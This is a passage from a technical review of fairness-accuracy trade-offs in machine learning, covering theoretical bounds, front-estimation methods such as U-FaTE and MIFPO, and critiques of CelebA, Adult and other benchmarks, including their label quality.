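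If 70 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men smile, the gap is 0.40. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.40, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.20 or more. The bound doesn't determine how the errors are split between the groups. With 100 people in each group, someone who knew every true label could reach the minimum by predicting "smiling" for 50 in each, which gives 20 errors per group. Predicting it for 70 in each also gives 40 errors, but all of them are on men.

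It also does little to limit overall accuracy when one group is small. With 900 women and 100 men, a classifier could satisfy parity by labelling every woman correctly and wrongly labelling 40 men as smiling. Its overall accuracy would still be 96 per cent.

The bound is zero when the base rates are equal or when the allowed ΔDP is as large as the base-rate gap. Equalized odds requires no loss of accuracy if perfect prediction is possible.

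Parity can reduce accuracy even when the bound is zero. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 40 per cent of each group smile, but the photographs reveal only whether the women are smiling. The most accurate classifier is right about every woman and predicts "not smiling" for every man, which gives 80 per cent accuracy and a ΔDP of 0.40. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity also predicts "smiling" for a random 40 per cent of the men, which lowers accuracy to 76 per cent.

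Zhao and Gordon tested their result on Adult, where the base rate of high income is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a gap of 0.197. They trained a network with an adversary and gave the adversary four different weights. The last column shows their bound applied to each result.

| Adversary's weight | ΔDP | Sum of the two error rates | Smallest sum the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
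| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Moving from no adversary to an adversary weight of 5 raised the bound by 0.157 but the observed errors by only 0.020, and overall accuracy fell from 84.3 to 83.4 per cent. The bound is a lower limit on total error, not on the extra error that fairness causes. A network that already misclassifies many people can reach parity largely by changing its predictions for people near the threshold, which adds few errors. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced ΔDP by only 0.004. The bound does not require that loss, so it looks like a failure of training.

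The same paper proves that the two groups' error rates will be close if hiding the attribute makes their representations similar, the labels have little noise, and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On Adult, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.106 with an adversary weight of 5, although ΔDP fell by more than four fifths.

### Two limits, with and without the photograph

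The base-rate bound ignores X, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is possible for a particular set of photographs. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* therefore defines two trade-offs. The label-space trade-off is the best that an oracle could do if it knew Y and A for everyone, so it depends only on the joint distribution of the two labels. The data-space trade-off is the best that an encoder can do when it must compute Z from X, so it can never be better than the label-space trade-off.

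An invented example shows the difference. The base rates are still 0.70 and 0.30, and each photograph reveals the person's sex and a signal, such as the shape of the mouth, that matches the smile label 90 per cent of the time for both sexes. The most accurate classifier follows the signal, so it predicts "smiling" for 66 per cent of women and 34 per cent of men, and ΔDP is 0.32. It can reach parity with the smallest loss of accuracy by changing its prediction to "not smiling" for 32 of every 100 women, all of whom have a signal that indicates smiling. Because 95 per cent of women with that signal are smiling, accuracy falls from 90 to 75.5 per cent.

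| ΔDP allowed | Label-space limit (%) | Data-space limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 75.5 |
| 0.10 | 85 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 90 | 84.5 |
| 0.32 | 96 | 90 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 90 |

With two groups and a yes-or-no target, the label-space limit on accuracy under demographic parity follows directly from the bound, without estimation. It equals 1 − (smaller group's share) × (base-rate gap − ΔDP). The data-space limit is harder to determine.

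The accuracy lost to fairness also depends on whether X reveals the sensitive attribute. If the encoder got only the signal and not the person's sex, any classifier that followed the signal would favour women. Parity would require ignoring the signal, which would reduce accuracy to 50 per cent. An encoder can therefore need information about sex to hide sex well. Images of faces usually contain that information, but a table without a column for sex may not.

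### How U-FaTE estimates the two fronts

The Utility-Fairness Trade-Off Estimator (U-FaTE), from the same paper, estimates both fronts by training encoders. It builds on K-T_Opt, the method of *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*. K-T_Opt measures dependence with kernels, much as HSIC does, so it can calculate the best encoder exactly instead of searching for it by gradient descent. But K-T_Opt works on features that another network has extracted, handles only demographic parity, and doesn't reach every part of the front.

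U-FaTE trains the feature extractor too. It maximizes

(1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, A | Y = y)

where Dep is the kernel measure of dependence. The condition Y = y serves equal opportunity and equalized odds, and demographic parity drops it. Each training step has two halves:

1. With the feature extractor fixed, U-FaTE solves for the best encoder on top of it. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, a standard matrix calculation that finds the global optimum.
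2. With the encoder fixed, it improves the feature extractor by gradient descent.

An ordinary classifier then learns to predict Y from Z. Repeating the procedure for many values of λ, with five random seeds each, traces the data-space front. For the label-space front, the network also gets Y and A as inputs.

On CelebA, the target was "high cheekbones" and the sensitive attribute combined sex and age into four groups. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space front was almost flat at 100 per cent accuracy, because an oracle that predicts Y perfectly has no gap. The data-space front was about 20 points lower when large gaps were allowed and about 40 points lower when only small gaps were allowed. Most of the accuracy lost on this task therefore comes from limits on what an encoder can extract from the photographs.

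### How close trained models come

The paper compared five methods with the estimated data-space front on CelebA and on US census data from Washington State, where the task was to predict employment without revealing age. K-T_Opt came closest and was the most stable, but it left part of the range uncovered. So did FairHSIC and OptNet-ARL, an adversarial method that solves for its adversary exactly. Ordinary adversarial training (ARL) covered the whole range but varied most from run to run.

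The paper gives numerical distances only for FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age. The target was sex and the sensitive attribute was race, in seven groups. These are the results for equal opportunity, with gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equal opportunity gap | Distance from data-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 93.39 | 1.34 | 0.448 |
| FairHSIC | 91.02 | 1.33 | 0.445 |
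| OptNet-ARL | 92.94 | 1.70 | 0.598 |
| U-FaTE's estimate | 96.17 | 0.263 | |

The three methods were three to five points less accurate than the estimate, and their fairness gaps were at least five times as large. For equalized odds and demographic parity, they were one to six points less accurate, and their gaps were two to three times as large.

The distance column is much less informative than the accuracies and gaps. It is meant to weight accuracy and fairness equally, but the formula divides each difference by a maximum. The published distances match a maximum of about 100 for accuracy and 1.70 for the gap, so differences in accuracy barely affect the distance. For example, FairHSIC ranks ahead of ARL because its gap is 0.01 points smaller, although ARL is 2.4 points more accurate.

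The paper also placed more than 1,000 pre-trained models on the same plots. About 100 were CLIP models, which match images to text descriptions and can classify photographs without training on the task. On CelebA they were inaccurate and far from the data-space front, perhaps because captions rarely mention cheekbones. On FairFace they were accurate, but the more accurate ones were less fair.

The researchers trained a simple logistic classifier on the features of the other 900 or so models, which were image classifiers. On CelebA, the most accurate of these reached the data-space front, but only where disparities are large. Their equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps exceeded 11 points and their ΔDP exceeded 20, as expected for models not trained to be fair. Without special training, then, large general-purpose models can match the estimated accuracy limit but don't reach the part of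 the front where disparities are small.

Some of the image classifiers did better than the data-space front on FairFace. The more natural explanation is that U-FaTE's estimate of the front was too low there. The paper instead suggests that the classifiers benefited from extra training data, and labels the area between the two fronts "possible with extra data". This doesn't fit its own definition well, because the data-space front is supposed to be a property of the distribution of X, Y and A, and to cover the best encoder that could exist. A pre-trained network is also a function of the photograph, so it should lie on or below the front. More training data can help find a better function, but it can't raise the limit on what any function achieves.

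### Computing the front without an encoder

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) avoid training encoders in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*. Their method, MIFPO, is based on results about the structure of optimal representations when unfairness is measured by the statistical distance between the two groups' representations.

The factorization result implies that the encoder needs only the person's sex and the probability, given everything in the photograph, that the person is smiling. If two women both have a 0.8 chance of smiling, an optimal representation can treat them identically, however different they look. This reduces the millions of pixel values in each photograph to the person's sex and one number between 0 and 1.

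By the invertibility theorem, each value of Z in an optimal representation needs to come from at most one kind of woman and one kind of man, where a "kind" is all the people of one sex with the same probability of smiling. Hiding sex then amounts to pairing kinds of women with kinds of men and giving both kinds in a pair the same Z.

Pairing women and men at the same value of Z adds errors only if the two groups would otherwise have received different predictions. Suppose women with a 0.9 chance of smiling share a value of Z with equally many men whose chance is 0.7. The classifier predicts "smiling" for all of them, as it would have without the pairing, so the error rate stays at 0.2. If the men's chance is 0.3 instead, the average chance is 0.6, so the classifier still predicts "smiling" for everyone, and the error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

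In the example with the 90 per cent signal, 34 per cent of each group can be paired as "smiling" and another 34 per cent as "not smiling" without losing accuracy. That leaves 32 per cent of the women, who are almost certainly smiling, and 32 per cent of the men, who almost certainly aren't. Together, their average probability of smiling is 0.5, so the classifier can only guess. Accuracy is again 75.5 per cent.

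When some unfairness is allowed, a pair may share one value of Z in equal numbers and another in unequal numbers. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that a limited number of copies of each pair approximates every possible representation, and they use five. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier for each group to estimate the probability of the target label, and calibrate it, so that among people given a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent have the label.
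2. Sort each group's probabilities into bins and count the people in each bin.
3. Choose how to distribute each bin over the values of Z so that the expected error is as small as possible and the statistical distance stays within the chosen limit.

With 20 bins per group there are 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 possible values of Z and 4,000 probabilities to choose, regardless of the size or number of the photographs. The constraints are linear and the error is a concave function of the probabilities, so there can be several local minima. The solver that Kozdoba and colleagues use doesn't guarantee finding the global one. They saw no sign of this problem in practice, and note that slower methods would guarantee the global minimum.

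They compared MIFPO with five representation methods, including FNF and FARE, on patient records and on census data about income. MIFPO's front matched or beat the others at almost every point. They also proved that, for accuracy and ΔDP, representations and classifiers have the same best front, since a representation with only two values is enough. This let them test fair classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and law school records. FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into boosted decision trees, and a method that adjusts each group's threshold were both considerably less accurate than the front.

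Kozdoba and colleagues also criticize these classifiers because none of their settings gave a ΔDP above 0.2. On Adult, at least, this is not a fault, because a plain network has a ΔDP of about 0.19 there, and a higher ΔDP would make the model less fair without making it more accurate.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, reach a similar reduction from decision theory. They show that, of all possible decision rules, the best apply a separate threshold in each group to the probability of a positive label. For demographic parity, everyone above the threshold gets a positive decision. For some other fairness measures, the best rule can favour people with a *lower* probability, which would be hard to justify to a loan applicant. Drawing the front requires only the distribution of probabilities in each group. In an invented population of two groups, they tried 1,000 thresholds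 of each type per group, four million combinations in all, and kept the rules that no other rule beat. Numerical predictions such as incomes need a different approach. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, describe moving along the front between squared error and disparity as gradually shifting each group's predictions towards a common average distribution.

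### When equalized odds costs accuracy

Only an oracle can satisfy equalized odds with no loss of accuracy, which is the case the flat label-space front describes. Suppose the smile signal is right 60 per cent of the time for both sexes, with base rates still 0.70 and 0.30. A woman whose signal is "not smiling" still has a 0.61 probability of smiling. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the signal and predicts "smiling" for every woman and no man. It is right 70 per cent of the time and has the largest possible equalized odds gap, 1. A classifier that follows the signal alone has a gap of zero but is right only 60 per cent of the time, so equalized odds lowers accuracy by ten percentage points here.

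Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a general version of this. ("Separation" is another name for the condition behind equalized odds.) The paper measures usefulness by I(Ŷ; Y), the information that the prediction carries about the true label. It measures unfairness by I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information that the prediction adds about sex for someone who already knows the label. This is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. The two quantities add up to the total information that the prediction carries about Y and A together:

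I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; Y, A)

The sum has an upper limit, but this doesn't by itself force a trade-off, because a good predictor might reach the limit through Y alone. Xu's main theorem also assumes that the input X contains no information about sex beyond what the label contains and, roughly, that every label occurs in every group. Under these assumptions, the most useful predictor that satisfies equalized odds is exactly as useful as the best predictor that ignores sex, so any more useful predictor must violate equalized odds.

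The first assumption holds for the smile signal but rarely for a photograph, which shows a person's sex whether or not the person smiles. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not satisfy it. The assumption seems to hold approximately on Adult, because a network trained without the sensitive attribute had almost no violation. Adding the attribute as an input made the network more useful and increased the violation, as the theorem predicts.

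As with accuracy and ΔDP, choosing at random between models makes this front concave, provided that developers record which model they used. Xu proves that mixing two models is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on it. Each further equal reduction in unfairness then loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. On Bank, a dataset about a marketing campaign, removing most of the equalized odds violation barely reduced accuracy, but removing the last small part to reach exact equalized odds reduced it much more.

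Concavity also gives a quick way to estimate how much usefulness a model must give up to be fair. Suppose a model without A as an input has a usefulness of 0.30 and a violation of 0.02, and a model with A has 0.33 and 0.05. The line through these two points falls to a usefulness of 0.28 at zero violation. If both models were on the front, no model with zero violation could have a usefulness above 0.28. Trained models usually lie below the front, so this is a rough estimate, not a strict limit.

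On CelebA, several methods looked similarly fair when judged by their yes-or-no predictions, but the probabilities behind those predictions still depended on sex. Their distance from the fairness-accuracy front therefore depended on which output was measured. A method that directly penalized I(Ŷ; A | Y) also reduced the dependence in the probabilities and remained accurate.

### Fronts estimated from a sample

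The best possible front is defined for a population, but researchers estimate it by fitting a model to a sample. Errors in the model can make the estimated front better or worse than the true one.

MIFPO calculates errors from the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model makes the front too high. If the smile signal is right 90 per cent of the time but the model's probabilities imply 95 per cent, the front will start at 95 per cent accuracy, which no classifier can reach. The calibration step is meant to prevent this, but it needs enough data to work.

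If a model is calibrated but misses useful information, the front computed from it is too low. Suppose the model extracts a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, although a better model would get 90. MIFPO would then put the accuracy limit under exact parity at 70.3 per cent instead of 75.5. Every point on the lower front is achievable, but a better network could exceed it. This matters more for photographs than for tables. Kozdoba and colleagues used boosted decision trees on tables, where these are strong models. For images, their software expects the user to supply the classifiers, so the front would be only as good as those classifiers.

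This may be why MIFPO matched or beat its rivals at almost every point rather than at every point. No method should beat a true limit, though noise in the test data could also produce a few exceptions. Kozdoba and colleagues report that repeated runs give practically identical results, which shows that the solver is stable but not how far the front would move with a different sample. Wilms and Heitz state that an estimated front varies with both the quality of the prediction model and the size of the test set.

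U-FaTE's estimate of the front has errors in both directions. The paper says that it uses all available examples and holds none back for testing, which tends to make the front look better than it is. But it lists 182,637 training examples for CelebA, which has more than 200,000, so it is unclear how strictly it followed this rule. The gradient-descent half of the training may not find the best features, which would make the front look worse than it is, and the paper describes its estimates as probably suboptimal. The models that beat the front on FairFace suggest that the second error can outweigh the first.

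Sampling noise matters most at the fair end of a front, where gaps are small. An exactly fair classifier that predicts "smiling" for half of each group will, by chance, show a ΔDP of about 0.018 on average when tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men. A test of this size can't reliably distinguish a model on the front with a true ΔDP of zero from one with a true ΔDP of 0.02.

More categories make the problem much worse. Xu gives a formula for how far the standard estimate of I(Ŷ; A | Y) overshoots on average in large samples:

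K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_A − 1) / 2n

where each K is the number of possible values and n is the number of examples. For CelebA, with two values each and about 203,000 photographs, the overshoot is about 0.000005. Another of Xu's tests uses 20 occupations, nine racial groups and only 2,576 people. The formula gives 0.59, more than a quarter of the largest value that the quantity could have. It is only approximate at this size, and applies to yes-or-no predictions of each occupation more than to the probabilities that Xu's method uses in training. Still, a violation measured on so few people could be mostly noise. Xu also tested a version with 576,000 people, for which the formula gives 0.003.

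These problems affect the base-rate bound much less, because it needs only two proportions and no model. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimated base-rate gap is accurate to about 0.04, and the error is far smaller with groups as large as CelebA's. The bound is often too loose to rank methods, but a published result that violates it by more than sampling error must contain a mistake.

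## What do CelebA and the other benchmarks measure?

CelebA has 40 labels, and researchers have built very different tests from them. The best possible fairness-accuracy front depends on how often the target label occurs in each group, so a CelebA score means little without the names of the labels used.

### The photographs and their labels

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, gathered by searching the web for their names. Each photograph has a yes-or-no value for each of 40 attributes, from "wearing hat" to "attractive". Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that CelebA's creators credit the labels to "a professional labeling company" but don't describe its procedure or estimate its accuracy.

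CelebA's standard split has 162,770 photographs for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing, and nobody appears in more than one part. The test set has about 20 photographs per person, so it shows only about 1,000 people. Someone who is bald in one photograph is usually bald in the next, so error margins that treat the 19,962 photographs as independent are too narrow.

### One dataset, many tasks

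A researcher picks one of CelebA's forty labels as the target and one or more others as sensitive attributes. This allows 1,560 pairs of a target and a single sensitive attribute, and more if sensitive attributes are combined. *Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues, 2021) introduces GroupVAE, which learns from pairs of images, and uses two targets. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) changes the mix of photographs as well as the choice of labels.

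| Source | Target | Sensitive attribute | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues (FFVAE) | Heavy makeup | Chubby, eyeglasses, male, and pairs of these | ΔDP |
| Tran and colleagues (GroupVAE) | Bald | Male, young | ΔDP |
| Tran and colleagues (GroupVAE) | Attractive | Big nose, heavy makeup, male, wearing lipstick | ΔDP |
| Park and colleagues (FSCL+) | Attractive, big nose, bags under eyes | Male, young | Equalized odds |
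| *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (U-FaTE) | High cheekbones | Sex and age combined, four groups | ΔDP, equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| FADES and CAD-VAE | Smiling | Male | ΔDP, equalized odds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Smiling, in resampled subsets | Male | Equalized odds, accuracy of the worst group |

Three of the four sensitive attributes that Tran and colleagues use for "attractive" are strongly correlated, although they argue that the four correlate weakly with one another. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the labels, found correlations of 0.80 between heavy makeup and lipstick, −0.67 between heavy makeup and "male", and −0.79 between lipstick and "male". A representation that hides sex will therefore hide much of the information about makeup and lipstick, so the four published gaps are closer to two separate tests than to four.

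Park and colleagues chose the targets that correlate most with their sensitive attributes, then dropped the extreme cases. They rejected heavy makeup, which FFVAE used as a target, because the test set contains only 22 men with that label. Changing the prediction for one of those photographs would move the men's true positive rate by 4.5 percentage points. Creager and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring ΔDP, but some of their subgroups are also small. Based on the label frequencies below, fewer than 200 of the test photographs would show women labelled chubby.

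### How common each label is

In Park and colleagues' count of the CelebA training set, 64,589 of 94,509 women (68 per cent) and 19,014 of 68,261 men (28 per cent) are labelled attractive. Women therefore make up 77 per cent of the images labelled attractive, and men 23 per cent. Boedi and Grabner (2021), in *Learning to Ignore*, reverse this proportion, writing that about 77 per cent of the images of women and 23 per cent of the images of men are labelled attractive. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) gives the same 77 per cent and describes it correctly. The mistake would raise the base-rate gap from 0.40 to 0.54 and lower the best accuracy possible under exact parity from 83 to 77 per cent.

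The next table gives the frequency of five common targets. The row for "attractive" uses Park and colleagues' counts. The other rows are estimates based on three figures: the frequency of each label among 10,136 photographs that Wu and colleagues studied, the share of each label's images that show women (from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*), and the share of training images that show women, which is 58 per cent. The estimates could be off by several points because Wu and colleagues' photographs differ from the training set, with 56 per cent labelled attractive, compared with 51 per cent.

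| Label | All images (%) | Women (%) | Men (%) | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer (%) | Best accuracy at exact parity between the sexes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 51 | 68 | 28 | 51 | 83 |
| Smiling | 50 | 56 | 42 | 50 | 94 |
| High cheekbones | 47 | 58 | 31 | 53 | 89 |
| Heavy makeup | 40 | 68 | under 1 | 60 | 71 |
| Bald | 3 | under 1 | 7 | 97 | 97 |

The last column is the label-space limit. For heavy makeup, an oracle would reach 71 per cent accuracy by predicting that 68 per cent of men wear it. No method can do well on this task under exact parity, so low accuracy there is little evidence of a method's quality.

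Smiling resembles the running example but has a smaller base-rate gap, about 0.14 instead of 0.20. Several of the autoencoders in the earlier CelebA comparison, including FADES, had a ΔDP of about 0.13, so by this measure they removed almost none of the disparity.

The limits also reveal mistakes in published results. A classifier for "attractive" with a ΔDP of 0.02 between the sexes can be at most about 84 per cent accurate, yet Tran and colleagues report 97.9 per cent for GroupVAE. Nearly half of CelebA's photographs have the label for high cheekbones, but *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* calls it rare. It may be rare in the captions on which large image models train.

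### When always answering "no" wins

A classifier that answers "not bald" for every photograph is right about 97 per cent of the time. It never predicts that a woman or a man is bald, so its ΔDP is zero and its false positive rates are equal for both groups, but it misses every bald man. Boedi and Grabner warn that low true positive rates produce very small gaps between groups in such models.

For the baldness label, the useless classifier that calls no one bald is also the most accurate possible under exact parity. Nearly all the people labelled bald are men, so a classifier that satisfies parity must either call no one bald, which gives errors on 3 per cent of the photographs, or call 7 per cent of women bald, which gives errors on 4 per cent.

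A rule for choosing between models can make this worse. Tran and colleagues select the model with the highest FairGap, which is accuracy minus the average ΔDP over the sensitive attributes. If sex is the only sensitive attribute counted, a classifier that always answers "no" has a FairGap of 0.97. A classifier that matches every label has an accuracy of 1 and a ΔDP of 0.07, so its FairGap is 0.93 and the rule would choose the one that always answers "no" instead.

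Rare labels also limit how unfair an accurate classifier can be. If 7 per cent of men are bald and a classifier is 98 per cent accurate, its ΔDP between the sexes can't be much above 0.12, even if every mistake is a man wrongly called bald. The gaps of 0.95 and 0.99 that Tran and colleagues report for two ordinary classifiers on this task must therefore be errors.

The problem also affects labels other than baldness. About 20 per cent of the training photographs are labelled "bags under eyes", so always answering "no" would be right about 80 per cent of the time. In Park and colleagues' comparison, MFD, which trains one network to imitate another's features with the group differences averaged out, had 79.0 per cent accuracy on this label and an equalized odds gap of 0.087 between the sexes. If the test set has a similar share of positives, always answering "no" would have been slightly more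 accurate, with a gap of zero.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is a simple way to deal with this, because a constant answer always gets 50 per cent. None of the papers in the table of tasks uses it as the main measure, but Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of the worst group, which serves a similar purpose because a constant "no" gets zero.

### How reliable the labels are

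In one check by Wu and colleagues, two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs for all 40 attributes. They agreed at least 95 per cent of the time on only 12 attributes. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of photographs in CelebA that show the same image of a face, perhaps with different brightness or cropping, and counted how often the original labels within a pair contradicted each other.

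| Label | Disagreements between two annotators, of 1,000 | Contradictions in CelebA, of 5,068 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 |
| Young | 169 | 190 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Male | 23 | 12 |
| Bald | 18 | 25 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 |

The two annotators agreed on high cheekbones about as often as they would have by chance. CelebA's own labels are much more consistent, with 343 contradictions where random labelling at the same frequency would have given about 2,500. The labelling company seems to have followed some rule, which may have depended more on expression than on bone structure. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* groups high cheekbones with smiling among the labels that go together, and smiling does lift the cheeks. U-FaTE's target may therefore be partly a smile label.

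The contradictory labels also limit measured accuracy. A classifier that gives both copies of a face the same answer must get one wrong whenever their labels differ. For "attractive", this causes at least 482 errors on 10,136 photographs, which caps accuracy at about 95 per cent. Ordinary classifiers reach only about 80 per cent, so most of their errors have other causes.

The third check was an audit of the 12 attributes that people can label consistently. For each attribute, two people agreed on the right answer for at least 500 photographs with each original value. The "bald" label was wrong for 43 per cent of the photographs that had it, while the "not bald" label was wrong for only 0.4 per cent. Of the labels saying that a person had a beard, 39 per cent were wrong. The label for sex was much more accurate, with errors in 4.2 per cent of the photographs labelled male and 0.2 per cent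 of the rest.

At these error rates, a set of 1,000 photographs with 30 labelled bald would contain 13 false "bald" labels and 4 bald people whom the labels miss. A classifier that always agreed with the auditors would therefore match the CelebA labels on 98.3 per cent of the photographs, while one that always answered "no" would match 97.0 per cent, only 1.3 points less.

Some of these errors come from vague definitions. Wu and colleagues note, for example, that nobody defined how much hair a bald person may have. They also suspect that the original annotators saw whole photographs, while their own annotators saw cropped faces. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), which scores how likely each label is to be wrong, also found many inconsistent labels for hats, beards and eyeglasses. Correcting labels can help. Wu and colleagues cleaned the labels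 for "mouth slightly open" by checking 60,858 photographs by hand, and the resulting model was more accurate than any previously reported for that label. They also added a third value, "information not visible", for cases such as a microphone held in front of the mouth.

### "Male" and "attractive"

"Male" is among CelebA's most consistent labels, but annotators can agree about a face and still be wrong about the person. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that computer vision research has treated gender only as binary. They cite Scheuerman and Brubaker, who argue that engineers and scientists have had a large part in defining these categories. CelebA has a single yes-or-no label, so everyone not labeled "male" counts as a woman, and there is no value for people who are neither or whose sex the annotator couldn't tell.

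Perceived sex is a reasonable thing to measure if the concern is that software will treat people differently because of how they look. But the test can't show how a system treats people whom annotators misclassify, and ΔDP between CelebA's two groups can be zero even when there is a large disparity for them.

The "Attractive" label is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an attribute that is hard to label because it is subjective, and the two annotators' 377 disagreements support this. The label also depends on sex in a way that seems to reflect the annotators' taste. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* sorted the photographs into seven clusters by their other attributes. In six, annotators had marked a higher share of women than of men as attractive. The exception was the cluster with beards, baldness, double chins and grey hair. A classifier with no equalized odds gap on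 this task could still reproduce the annotators' preference.

Researchers keep using CelebA's "Attractive" label because it is convenient for stress-testing a method. About half the photographs have the label, so a classifier that always gives the same answer does badly, and the label correlates strongly with both sex and age. These properties don't make the resulting classifier desirable.

### Datasets with a correlation built in

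Some researchers resample CelebA to control the correlation between the target and the sensitive attribute. Zhang and colleagues define a bias degree β as the share of photographs in which the two match the stereotype. If the target is smiling and the sensitive attribute is sex, a sample of 1,000 photographs with β = 0.9 has 450 smiling women, 450 men who are not smiling, 50 smiling men and 50 women who are not smiling. The base-rate gap is 2β − 1 = 0.8. At β = 0.5 there is no correlation. On the estimates above, the unaltered dataset has a β of about 0.57, so its correlation is much weaker than in a sample with β = 0.9. In one of their examples, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 95.4 per cent of smiling women but only 70.1 per cent of smiling men.

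UTKFace gives researchers similar freedom. Its faces come from two older collections and from web searches, and it has no standard split. Park and colleagues used sex as the target and ethnicity, reduced to Caucasian or not, as the sensitive attribute. In their most biased training set, 80 per cent of the Caucasian faces and 20 per cent of the others are male. Their test set is balanced, so the base-rate gap there is zero and parity need not reduce accuracy. A model that stops using ethnicity as a clue to sex can therefore become both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy did improve together on a balanced set of cat and dog photographs in the same paper. Accuracy and ΔDP are much less likely to improve together on the ordinary CelebA test set, where the base rates differ.

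DSpritesUnfair removes the labelling problem altogether. The original DSprites has about 700,000 computer-drawn images of a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, in every combination of six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. The true value of every factor is known exactly, and the factors are independent. To create a fairness problem, Creager and colleagues drew each pair of shape and horizontal position with probability proportional to

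(i_S / n_S)^q_S + (i_X / n_X)^q_X

where i is the index of the value, n is the number of possible values, and the exponents are 1 for shape and 3 for position. They then reduced every factor to two values, so that position, for example, became left or right.

They describe the resulting correlation as positive, but the formula as printed makes it negative. With two shapes and two positions, both indexed 0 and 1, and exponents of 1, the four pairs have weights 0, 1, 1 and 2 (up to a constant). Shape 0 is then always on the right, while shape 1 is there two thirds of the time. ΔDP depends on the strength of the correlation but not its sign, and the strength depends on where the indices start. If they start at 0, about 93 per cent of squares and 61 per cent of the other shapes are on the right, a base-rate gap of 0.31. If they start at 1, the gap is 0.09. The code may differ from the formula,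 so the difficulty of the task is uncertain.

Tran and colleagues use the same name for a different dataset. Their training set favours pairs in which shape and position have similar values, with probability proportional to exp(−(s − x)² / 2σ²) and σ = 0.2. If both factors run from 0 to 1, only about 1 per cent of squares are on the right, compared with two thirds of the other shapes. All their classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate on the test set with gaps below 0.01, which is possible only if the base rates there hardly differ. Comparing the methods on that test set therefore can't show which one handles the correlation best.

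### Tables about people and places

Adult, the most common tabular benchmark, contains census records with 14 attributes for about 49,000 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Always answering "no" is right for 69 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women, and its ΔDP is zero because everyone gets the same prediction, so the accuracies of 84 to 86 per cent in earlier sections are less impressive than they look. Adult also shows that deleting the sex column isn't enough to remove the gap in predictions between men and women. Boedi and Grabner trained one ordinary network with the column and one without it. Both were 85 per cent accurate, and ΔDP was 0.16 with the column and 0.17 without it.

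Communities and Crime has about 120 statistics on each neighbourhood, and the target is violent crime per head. The sensitive attributes that Creager and colleagues used are the Black share of the population, the average income of Black residents and the share of people who speak English poorly. A small ΔDP here means the model treats two kinds of neighbourhood alike. This is weaker than treating two groups of people alike, because a neighbourhood that is 40 per cent Black also has many residents who are not.

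### Which conclusions carry over

Park and colleagues compared the same methods, using the same network, on nine CelebA tasks. Their own method, FSCL+, had the smallest equalized odds gap on all nine, and the five other fairness methods they tested had smaller gaps than an ordinary classifier on every task. So the fairness methods still helped, and FSCL+ still did best, when the labels changed.

The size of the benefit varied with the attribute being predicted. Gradient reversal cut the gap between women and men by a tenth for "attractive" and by more than half for "bags under eyes". Changing only the sensitive attribute could also change the ranking of methods other than FSCL+. For "attractive", MFD had the second-smallest gap between women and men (0.074), after FSCL+. Between younger and older people, its gap was 0.149, slightly larger than that of gradient reversal (0.147).

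Results on smiling are a poor guide to results on harder labels. *CAT* (2022) sorts CelebA's labels by how much bias they produce. Smiling, eyeglasses and "young" are in the group that produces little, with an equalized odds gap below 5 points. Attractive, heavy makeup and bald are in the group most closely tied to sex. High cheekbones and chubby are among the labels that remain biased even when the training data have equal numbers of women and men. In the CAD-VAE preprint, the equalized odds gap on attractive is more than ten times the gap on smiling.

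A method that does best on drawn shapes may not do best on photographs, as FFVAE's results showed. Some tasks also have no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* plots no trade-off curves for FairFace because a model can become fairer on that dataset without losing accuracy.

When weakly and fully supervised methods tie, the strength of the evidence that they perform equally well depends on the target attribute. A tie on "attractive" is informative because the base-rate gap is 0.40 and a constant answer is wrong half the time. A tie at 98 per cent on "bald" is weaker evidence, since the methods may have learned equally well but could also both be predicting "no" every time.

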